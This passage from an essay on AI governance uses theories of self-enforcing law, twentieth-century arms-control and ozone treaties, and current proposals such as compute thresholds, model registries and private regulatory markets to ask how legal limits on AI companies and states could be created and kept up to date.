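People with money to lend and seats in Parliament gained most directly from the settlement. In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), North, Wallis and Weingast think legal limits normally begin this way. In most past societies, they argue, several powerful people could each raise a fighting force. These people kept the peace by sharing out privileges, such as land, offices and monopolies, that would lose their value if fighting broke out.

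Elites who live off privileges quarrel over them and benefit from a court that settles the quarrels, so law appears first among elites. Over time, a privilege that one lord holds because of who he is can become a right that every lord holds, which is easier to extend to other people. The book's other conditions for opening the system beyond the elite are organisations that outlive their founders, including the state itself, and political control of the armed forces.

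The same reasoning explains who gets left out. In *The logic of commitment*, Gowder (2016) argues that law is unlikely to survive unless it serves the people whose power is needed to enforce it. In Athens, poor male citizens had equal legal rights because their numbers and arms kept magistrates within the law. Women, slaves and resident foreigners, who lacked that power, did not get those rights. Gowder expects law that serves a broader group to generally last longer, since a larger group can resist in more circumstances. He offers this as a bold claim for others to test, and accepts that the trend could take a very long time.

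If AI followed this pattern, the first effective limits would probably be ones that leading companies and governments wanted to impose on each other, such as rules against stealing models. Protection for everyone else would depend on whether they had anything the leaders needed.

### A balance that technology can upset

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson apply a similar idea to whole societies. They argue that liberty survives only while the state and society are each strong enough to check the other. A state becomes despotic if society is weak, but people also need a strong state to protect them from feuds and local bosses. The two have to keep growing together, because citizens will lose control of a state that gains new abilities unless they also get better at organising.

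Limits that depend on a balance of power can fail quickly once that balance is lost. In the United States before the Civil War, politicians kept the numbers of free and slave states roughly equal, which gave each side a veto in the Senate. Weingast argues in *American Civil War Project* that slaveholders had good reason to feel threatened once this balance had failed and Lincoln had won the 1860 election. Eleven of the fifteen slaveholding states seceded. The case is also a reason to be wary of balance as an ideal, since the arrangement had protected slavery and enslaved people had no say in it.

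Technology can cause a shift of this kind. Gowder imagines a king whose nobles hold him to the law because he depends on their soldiers. If he learns to run a central army, the nobles can no longer resist him alone. They may ally with the merchants, and the law may then widen to include the merchants too, or the king may become a dictator. In the English case, North and Weingast think the opposition to Charles I would probably have failed if he had had a standing army, as the kings of France and Spain did.

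In *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), the economist Samuel Hammond describes liberal democracy as "the byproduct of a contingent technological equilibrium", one that AI will almost certainly change. Individual rights came to depend on central states that could tax, keep records and run courts, and those abilities depended on technologies such as printing. Hammond cites a study by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who used the uneven spread of railways and the telegraph in the United States between 1817 and 1905 and found that the federal bureaucracy grew as politicians became better able to monitor distant officials.

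Hammond thinks AI will probably spread faster through private firms than through government, which would weaken the state. Its leaders might then respond out of fear with total surveillance. Hammond also thinks constitutional rights could push surveillance into private hands. If AI made lie detection almost perfect, an American defendant could still refuse the test, but an employer might run it secretly on a recording of a job interview.

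His historical argument is much stronger than his forecast. Technology clearly affected how large and capable states became, but it does not follow that AI will upset the balance badly enough to destroy liberal government. His theory is also hard to prove wrong, because it allows for either anarchy or despotism. Still, a society can want to preserve the balance without knowing which of the two would follow if it were lost.

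### Whether the conditions hold for AI

All these accounts rely on much the same conditions. No party can be strong enough to ignore the rest. When one party breaks the rules, the others have to notice and agree that it did, and the violator has to end up worse off for it. The parties also have to expect to keep dealing with each other.

For AI companies these conditions partly hold today. More than one company builds frontier models, and each depends on chip makers, electricity suppliers, staff and customers, who could refuse to deal with it. Governments can fine companies or close them. Companies have a harder time limiting a government, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon. A government that depends on a company's software may also hesitate to punish that company. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, notes that in 2021 a senior executive of the software company Palantir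 said its mission was to become "the US government's central operating system".

Breaches are much harder to detect now than they were in the 1690s. Lenders knew at once if the government missed an interest payment, but a company that trains a more dangerous model than it agreed to may leave little trace outside its own buildings.

The worst case is when a breach could bring a decisive lead, an advantage so large that rivals could never catch up or resist. In the earlier game, the ruler gets 4 by obeying and 6 from a successful breach, but nothing if the groups detect the breach and resist together. If *q* is the chance that they detect and resist it, breaking the rule is worth 6(1 − *q*) to him, and he will obey when *q* is above one third. If success is instead worth 40, because the winner would never have to face their resistance again, *q* has to be above 90%. Secrecy makes that harder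 to reach because it lowers the chance of detection. Repeated dealings do not help either, because the winner no longer needs anybody's cooperation.

Even the prospect of one side gaining a lead can undo an agreement. Powell (2004) shows mathematically that large, rapid changes in relative power can produce costly conflict, because the side that expects to become stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. The other side may then prefer to fight, or to race, while it still has a chance. This commitment problem is one of the main difficulties for any AI treaty between states.

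How far this applies depends on whether any lead would be decisive, which nobody knows. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the use of AI spreads slowly, a company or country that got ahead would still need factories, armies or customers to turn its lead into power, and rivals would have time to respond. Even so, a rule can collapse if the governments and companies bound by it mistakenly believe that a lead would be decisive.

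Under any of these assumptions, obeying would be easier if the loser had less to lose. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015) argue in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* that a lasting constitution has to lower the stakes of politics for both ordinary citizens and powerful elites, and give citizens clear limits to rally around. For AI, lowering the stakes might mean agreeing to share the economic gains so that coming second is tolerable. The agreement would also have to be credible, and a leader who could seize everything later might not keep it.

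### The objection that law protects the strong

Veitch thinks people who want law to restrain AI are relying on "a fictional past". In his view, legal systems have normally helped to build unaccountable private power. Until the 1990s, English law let a husband rape his wife without legal consequence, in a country nearly everyone considered to have the rule of law. Companies can now use trade secrecy and differences between countries' laws to avoid scrutiny, and the European Union's AI Act does not cover military and national security uses.

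He expects AI to make this worse. He uses the term "a-legality" for conduct that the law cannot classify as legal or illegal. He argues that an autonomous AI system is not a legal person and does not respond to punishment, so applying law to it would be futile.

Veitch anticipates the reply that law can change, as the law on marital rape did. He answers that holding AI power to account would mean giving up the parts of modern law that sustain capitalism, such as property, individual rights and legal personality.

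This is overstated. The House of Lords ended the marital exemption in 1991 without giving up any of these. Even reforms that attack property directly have succeeded. Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, though it paid the owners £20 million. The comparison with the horse also weakens his argument, because courts can hold the owner responsible for what a horse does, and an AI system usually has a developer and an operator. His argument is stronger for systems that run on decentralised networks with no identifiable owner.

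These replies don't refute his historical point, and the theories of self-enforcing rules support it. If law serves the people with the power to enforce it, it will often serve the rich. Gowder accepts that the rule of law helps people with some power defend it together, but cannot give power to people who have none. A law that told AI companies to serve the public would therefore achieve little unless people outside the companies could punish them, for example by striking, suing or refusing to buy.

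### Creating limits where none exist

Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, try to explain how ordinary people could enforce rules without a central authority. They can punish a wrongdoer by refusing to deal with him or by damaging his reputation. But they will do so together only if an institution publicly defines what counts as a wrong, and if its rules are clear, open, stable and general enough for most of them to want to support it. On this account, several of Fuller's requirements are practical conditions for cooperation as well as moral ideals.

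But Hadfield and Weingast say they do not yet know how to build a legal order where there is none. Other theories in this field also explain how limits survived much better than they explain how to create them. In Weingast's game, good and bad outcomes are equally stable, and the game gives no method for moving from a bad one to a good one. The English reached a good outcome with the help of a centuries-old Parliament, a civil war and a king who offended both parties at once, and nobody could plan to repeat that combination.

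The theories do give a reason to seek limits early. While several companies or countries are about equally strong and none is sure of winning, each can gain from a rule that binds them all. A company or country that has already pulled ahead has much less reason to agree.

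## Binding states to one another

States have no government above them to enforce treaties the way they enforce their own laws on companies. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states that have accepted its authority, and it has no police. In 1986 it ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. The Council can impose sanctions and authorise war, but any of its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can block a decision, so it is little use against them.

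Treaties between states therefore have to be self-enforcing. They can reward states for complying, penalize them for breaches, or do both. Governments made four major attempts at this in the twentieth century, with very different results.

| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives up what | All states hand dangerous atomic work to a world authority; the US later scraps its bombs | Most members forgo the bomb; five keep it and promise to negotiate disarmament | All members forgo biological weapons | All members phase out CFCs and similar chemicals, poorer countries more slowly |
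| How others see a breach | The authority runs the plants and inspects the rest | Inspectors check civil nuclear material | No inspections | National reports and measurements of the air |
| What follows a breach | Punishment that no state can veto | Referral to the Security Council, subject to veto | Complaint to the Security Council, subject to veto | Help first, then loss of treaty privileges |
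| How terms change | The authority redraws the line between safe and dangerous work | Any of the five can block an amendment | Amendments bind only states that accept them | A two-thirds vote can tighten existing limits for everyone |
| Members | None | 191, counting North Korea | Nearly 190 | 198 |
| Outcome | Soviet bomb in 1949 | Nine nuclear powers | Vast secret Soviet programme | About 99% of the listed chemicals gone |

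### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs and no other country had any. A committee under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, doubted that inspection alone could stop other countries from building bombs, because a country that legally ran its own enrichment plants could use them to make bomb material at any time. The committee proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. If a state seized one of the plants, other countries would know immediately that it was seeking a bomb.

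Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this to the United Nations in June. He added that no state should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal.

Baruch and Gromyko disagreed most about the order of events. Baruch wanted the controls to work before the United States gave up its bombs. Gromyko wanted states to ban the weapons and destroy them within three months, and to discuss controls afterwards. Baruch's order would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs and could change their minds. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. Neither side could credibly promise to do its part once the other had gone first, which is the commitment problem that Powell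 describes.

The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. A differently worded plan might not have done any better. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he had little reason to trust an authority in which American allies would outvote him.

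### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The two superpowers continued their arms race, but by the 1960s both wanted to keep other countries out of it. They drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together during the Vietnam War. It divides its members into five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 and everyone else. The others promise not to acquire the bomb and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their civil nuclear material. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Perhaps the greatest benefit is that a country can give up the bomb knowing that its neighbours have done the same.

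In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. There are nine today. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It is hard to know how much credit the treaty deserves, because American protection also made a bomb less necessary for countries such as Germany and Japan, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their programmes.

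The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has also had failures. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors regularly visited the sites it had declared. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Members can leave on three months' notice, so a state can acquire nuclear skills as a member and then withdraw. The Security Council's sanctions after North Korea's tests were painful but did not make the government disarm. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

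By the standard of the rule of law, the treaty's more basic fault is that it binds the weak much more tightly than the strong. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, largely through separate agreements between Washington and Moscow. All five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons, and no inspector or court can make them keep their promise to negotiate. The other members agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely anyway, presumably because an unequal treaty seemed safer than none.

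### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention treats its members equally. President Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors, and Western governments settled for a treaty without them because they thought no country would gain much by cheating.

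The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but they had no right under the convention to inspect the plant. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

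A treaty without inspections also fails to reassure honest members. Some Soviet scientists believed that the Americans were secretly doing the same, and the Americans had no good way to prove otherwise. In 2001, after more than six years of talks on an inspection system, the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspectors would miss cheats, because vaccine and weapons factories use much the same equipment, and that inspections would expose commercial secrets and American biodefence work.

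The Biological Weapons Convention has probably had some effect, since no government now openly claims a right to such weapons. But a state can publicly condemn a weapon and still build it, so the absence of such claims is weak evidence of compliance.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is by far the most successful of the four, and it had several features that the others lacked. The first was a restriction on trade. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so those countries lost more with each new member. Suppose a country loses 6 by giving up CFCs, and an outsider loses 0.1 for each member that refuses to trade with it. With 30 members, an outsider loses only 3, so it stays out. Once membership passes 60, it loses more by staying out than by joining, so every remaining country has a reason to join. Rich countries made and used most of the world's CFCs,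 so the treaty could pass such a threshold quickly.

Poorer countries had done little to cause the damage, and some doubted that they should pay to repair it. They already had ten more years to comply, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to cover their extra cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved over $4 billion of projects.

The members could also revise their commitments easily. The original treaty only required richer countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. As the science became more alarming, the members voted in 1990 to end this use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. For chemicals already on the list, such a vote binds every member without new ratification, but adding a chemical requires an amendment that each state must ratify.

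DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It opposed regulation for years and around 1980 shelved its research on substitutes, which would have cost more than CFCs and found few buyers while CFCs stayed legal. In 1986 it publicly supported international limits. By then it expected the American government to regulate CFCs anyway, and an international rule would bind its foreign competitors and create a market for the substitutes. These commercial reasons were enough for DuPont to support limits, though the growing evidence of harm probably mattered as well.

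Compliance has not been perfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. The ozone layer should recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

The problem was also unusually easy to solve. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of over $3 trillion, mainly from fewer skin cancer deaths. By its estimates, the country would have gained more than $1 trillion even if it had acted alone. A treaty needs much less enforcement when compliance is already in each state's interest than when it means giving up an advantage.

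### Whether the world needs a stronger authority

Bostrom doubts that treaties like today's would be enough for the worst technologies. If a small group anywhere could devastate civilisation, every state would have to police its territory well. If each of 195 states independently had a 99% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them would succeed is only 14%. If the danger comes from great powers with a motive to strike or to race, someone has to be able to stop them. He therefore sees a strong reason to want global governance that can reliably settle such conflicts, either through a world government or through treaties with real enforcement powers. He presents this as one consideration to weigh against the dangers of such power, which he also describes.

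The law professor Lerner (2018), in *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, had already argued the other side. His title refers to the biblical story in which God divides the builders of a great tower by giving them different languages, and he thinks the division did people good. A global body strong enough to enforce its rules everywhere would employ fallible people, and a mission to save humanity might make them readier to override anyone who disagreed. Voters would have no clear way to remove them. Lerner says this danger should not be exaggerated but belongs on the list of possible global catastrophes. The theories of self-enforcing rules support his concern, since a world tyranny would have no rival strong enough to bring it down.

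Lerner also doubts that states would ever agree, because those with much to gain from AI will judge its risks differently from those with little to gain. Similarly, a resident of Yakutsk in Siberia, where the average January temperature is −38°C, may not see global warming as urgent.

Bostrom's other arguments are weaker. He praises the Manhattan Project as the work of a politically accountable government, but voters knew nothing about it, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. He also values redundancy, and calculates that if ten independent teams each have a 10% chance of solving a problem, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. This is a good reason to spread research among many countries when one success is enough, as with vaccines or asteroid defence. But if ten laboratories each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the same calculation gives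 a 65% chance of disaster. Decentralisation therefore increases the danger when a single failure can cause a disaster, which is the situation Bostrom mostly worries about.

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that both anarchy and a world state would threaten people's security, and that states should instead bind one another through mutual restraints such as arms control. A more gradual approach is to pool powers a few at a time. Six European countries put their coal and steel under a common authority in 1951, and four decades later its successors had become a union whose members no longer expected to fight each other.

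The proposed Acheson-Lilienthal authority was another compromise. It would have had great power over uranium and none over schools, taxes or ordinary policing, so states would have kept the means to resist it. Such an authority seems the most promising model for AI if states ever want more than a treaty. But AI has uses in nearly every activity, so an authority over AI could gain influence over nearly everything.

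### Proposals for AI and the state of the talks

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless developers stop, published the most detailed draft treaty so far. It is written for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would put their AI chips in monitored facilities and ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, which is less than outside experts think OpenAI used for GPT-4. They would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, which would make the cap meaningless. The draft resolves most of the questions that caused earlier treaties to fail, but the two leading countries would have to give up far more than any country did under the Montreal Protocol.

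Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed something closer to deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that a state on the verge of dominance through AI would face sabotage by its rivals, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, and they want governments to make this threat clear and stable. Such deterrence needs no court or treaty, but it depends on rivals seeing the breakthrough coming, and a government that misread the signs could start a war over an ordinary data centre.

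Many others want a ban or firm limits but do not yet have a treaty text. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and dozens of organisations asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning. On the same day, American lawmakers unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). That week, world leaders at the UN called for restraint in the race to build superintelligence. Aguirre (2026) welcomed this in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* but wanted practical measures. Two of the companies in the race have also called for limits, according to Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026).

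The United States and China have agreed to much less. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree*, saw no major breakthroughs. The American version of the official statements in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese version to "AI". Trump dislikes the term AI, so his administration says "super intelligence" for the whole technology.

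In November the two leaders met again in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The governments have not published a way to detect a breach or a penalty for one. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

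The rivalry continues alongside the talks. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, his Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) reports that the United States and eight partners have also agreed to protect AI technology and supply chains from risks involving China. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

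### How far the earlier successes apply

AI has some of the features that helped the Montreal Protocol and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few companies build the most capable models, and they depend on chips that very few factories can make. Governments could refuse to sell those chips to countries outside an agreement, much as the ozone treaty's members refused to trade in CFCs. They could also offer access to useful AI systems in return for restraint, as the nuclear powers offered civil technology. The United States and China are rivals, but neither wants a terrorist group to have a model that helps it make a pandemic virus, so an agreement to keep such models out of others' hands is probably the easiest to reach. But it would repeat the nuclear treaty's inequality if the two countries placed no limits on themselves.

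AI lacks the more important features of the CFC case. DuPont could sell a substitute that cooled a refrigerator almost as well as CFCs. A government that wants the most capable AI to stay ahead of its rivals has no such substitute, because the capability that makes AI dangerous is often the one it wants. The United States would have gained by giving up CFCs alone, but a country that stopped AI development alone might fall behind. Scientists could detect illegal CFCs in the air thousands of kilometres away, while a forbidden training run can look much like a permitted one. In this respect AI is closer to biological weapons, where the treaty failed, although large data centres are much harder to hide than fermenters.

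There is also less agreement about the danger. By 1987 scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and nobody has an equally plain measurement of the risk from superintelligence. A serious accident might supply one, but governments would then have to negotiate in a hurry.

Control over chips is the best substitute for some of these missing features, but it may not last. Enriching uranium for a bomb is still slow and expensive eighty years after the first bomb, whereas training a model of a given ability quickly gets cheaper. A limit on computing power that covers every dangerous model one year could miss many a few years later. States would need something like the ozone treaty's power to tighten limits by vote, and would have to use it much more often.

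## Writing rules that keep up with the technology

Fuller wanted laws to be clear and stable so that people could plan around them. A law on advanced AI is hard to keep stable because companies release more capable models every few months and keep finding cheaper ways to train them. Rules left unchanged will soon cover the wrong systems, but if lawmakers constantly rewrite them, companies cannot plan and officials get repeated chances to change the rules to benefit their friends.

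### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Legislatures are slow partly by design. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

Acting sooner does not solve the problem. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people see the harm, the technology is part of the economy and changing it is slow and expensive. A ban on CFCs would have cost almost nothing in 1930, but by the time scientists discovered the harm, much of the world's refrigeration depended on them.

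Lawmakers who act early often guess wrong. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes a 1901 Minnesota law that required elevator operators to have licences, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

AI can make the dilemma worse. Once a developer releases a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies, so the period when change is easy may end on the day of release.

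### Precise rules and broad standards

A rule, such as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, sets out in advance what drivers may do, while a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves more for a judge to decide afterwards. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write but less to apply, so they are most worthwhile where the same situation comes up often.

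By that test, frontier AI looks better suited to standards, because only a few companies train the most capable models and each model differs from the last. A standard is also harder to evade than a numerical limit, since a company can keep a model just under the limit. But a vague standard gives officials the discretion that Dicey distrusted, and its meaning may become clear only after somebody has broken it, which is too late if the breach helps to start a pandemic.

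Some laws make companies write the details themselves. California's law on frontier AI (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A company can improve its methods without waiting for the legislature, but it must publish and justify any material change to the plan within 30 days. This keeps the law flexible, though it lets each company decide how much to promise.

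Even flexible laws must specify whom they cover, usually with a number. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a quantity known as training compute. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", which bring extra duties. Compute is convenient because developers can estimate it before training. But it is only a rough measure of danger, and it becomes less accurate as training methods improve.

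### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from the AI-industry research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a company trains a dangerous model with 10²⁷. If the compute needed to match that model falls by a factor of *g* each year, a new model can match it without exceeding the threshold after log(10²⁷/10²⁶)/log *g* years. The best guess for *g* is ten, which gives one year.

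| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until a 10²⁷ capability needs only 10²⁶ | Years until a 10²⁸ capability needs only 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 50-fold | 0.6 | 1.2 |

To keep covering the same capability, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold tenfold every year. If they took two years to pass an amendment, the threshold would be a hundred times too high when it arrived. Lowering the threshold would also eventually stop working. After four years at this rate, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²², which about fifty high-end graphics cards could perform in a month. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that regulation based on compute would probably become infeasible if progress did not slow.

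*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a finished model that reaches a given level of benchmark performance falls about five- to tenfold a year, partly because of competition and cheaper hardware. Lower running prices let more people use a dangerous model, but they do not bring a new model under a training threshold.

Estimates of training efficiency are uncertain. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and researchers must fit trends to a handful of models. Earlier estimates, several of which appear in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, were around three- or fourfold a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high extreme. The tenfold figure also implies that DeepSeek-V3 was about a million times more efficient to train than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. The Epoch AI article questions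 this because the two designs are not that different, and suggests that better training data may explain much of the gain.

Small developers may also benefit less than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that a modern design was 6 times as efficient as an older one at a very small scale, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the compute. If this pattern holds, dangerous capabilities would take longer to reach small, unmonitored computers than the table implies. But the experiments were far smaller than commercial training runs, so the evidence is suggestive at best. A legislator could reasonably plan for a threshold to last one to three years, and should not count on more.

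### Who should be able to change the number

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the law is meant to cover. It should rise as the leading companies spend more on compute if the law is meant to cover only them, and fall if the law is meant to cover a dangerous capability. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted the European threshold raised to reduce the burden on their own companies. California's legislature acknowledged the opposite worry, that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks, but left it to future legislation.

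One way to update rules faster is to let an agency change them. Winter and Bullock support this with the example of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. The legislature would have needed a new bill to correct the threshold, while an agency could have done so much sooner.

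California's current law doesn't go that far. Its Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature. The European Commission must itself amend its threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. It can also designate a model below the threshold if the model is as capable as those above it. This combination of a rule and a standard is sensible because it gives most companies a clear number and still lets regulators deal with unusual cases.

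Regulators do not always use their power to update rules. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, even though experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were about to cross the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Delegating to private bodies can be slow too. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations for technical standards on high-risk AI systems. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The delay was one reason the EU postponed the duties for those systems.

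Agencies are also less accountable to voters than legislatures are, and American courts have become less willing to let Congress delegate large decisions to agencies. Dickinson adds that procedural requirements have made formal rule-making in the United States so slow that agencies often issue informal guidance instead, which the public has less chance to contest.

Narrow delegation would avoid some of this. A legislature could let an agency change the threshold but not the duties or penalties, much as the members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on listed chemicals by vote. The legislature could also set a default, such as dividing the threshold by three every January unless the agency publishes reasons for a different figure. Companies could then plan for the changes, which would preserve much of what Fuller valued in stability. But a default based on today's estimates could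 be badly wrong, so the agency would still have to check it.

Expiry dates force lawmakers to look at a rule again. England's Licensing Act, under which officials censored books before publication, lapsed in 1695 because Parliament did not renew it. Expiry is a weaker check when renewal becomes routine. Congress set sixteen surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. With a dangerous technology, a deadlocked legislature could also let a necessary protection lapse. It would be safer to put an expiry date on the threshold than on the whole law, and to have a stricter threshold take over if lawmakers do nothing.

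### Registering models and identifying agents

All these methods depend on the government knowing what it is regulating. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that it mostly lacks this knowledge, because private companies hold it. Regulators can buy a car and crash it, but they cannot rebuild a frontier model to see how it works. Hadfield therefore wants lawmakers to focus less on what the rules say and more on legal infrastructure, meaning the registries, identities and procedures through which societies make and apply rules.

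With Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, Hadfield proposed a national registry of frontier models in 2023. A developer would have to tell the government how much compute and data it had used, where the data came from, what tests it had run and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. The information would be confidential, and the model would not have to pass any test. The original threshold for registration was just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. Hadfield chose it because the government lacked information about models beyond that point, and she did not claim that danger began there.

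Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, just as employers check that a worker is allowed to work. Developers, including foreign ones, would then need to register their models before selling them. If one developer discovered a serious danger, the government could suspend the registration of similar models and quickly stop their commercial use. Suspension would not stop a criminal who had already downloaded a model. Hadfield leaves open whether the checks should apply when a company runs a downloaded model for its own purposes.

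The registry seems worth having even for people who disagree about the danger, since it would help settle the disagreement at little cost. The power to suspend is more worrying because a minister could use it to punish a company for its politics. The law would need to state the grounds for suspension and let the company challenge the decision.

Hadfield also wants to register AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft AI, has proposed testing whether an agent could turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling goods online. Such an agent might sign contracts with suppliers, hire people and set prices. If it cheated a supplier, the supplier would have to find out whom to sue.

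Company law already addresses this problem by requiring an American business to give the state an address and name someone to receive legal papers, so a person with a claim does not have to track down the shareholders. A registered AI agent would similarly have a lasting public identity linked to an accountable person or company. If lawmakers later allowed agents to own property and be sued directly, the register would also have to record their assets. Anyone dealing with an agent would have to check its registration, which the government could revoke if the agent broke the rules. These measures would remove much of the profit from running an unlawful agent, but they would not prevent the harm from one built to steal or sabotage.

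### Private regulators under public supervision

Hadfield's most ambitious proposal is a "regulatory market", which she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It would work in four steps:

1. The government chooses an outcome. For example, a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than existing tools do.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which work out the tests and safeguards needed to achieve that outcome.
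3. Each AI company must sign up with a licensed regulator and meet its requirements.
4. The government checks the regulators' results and suspends or removes the licences of those that fail.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers, is a partial precedent. It is a private body that can fine its members or expel them from the market, and a government agency must approve its rules. But it has a monopoly, whereas Hadfield wants several regulators to compete, because nobody yet knows how to test AI systems reliably and competition would give investors a reason to pay for better methods.

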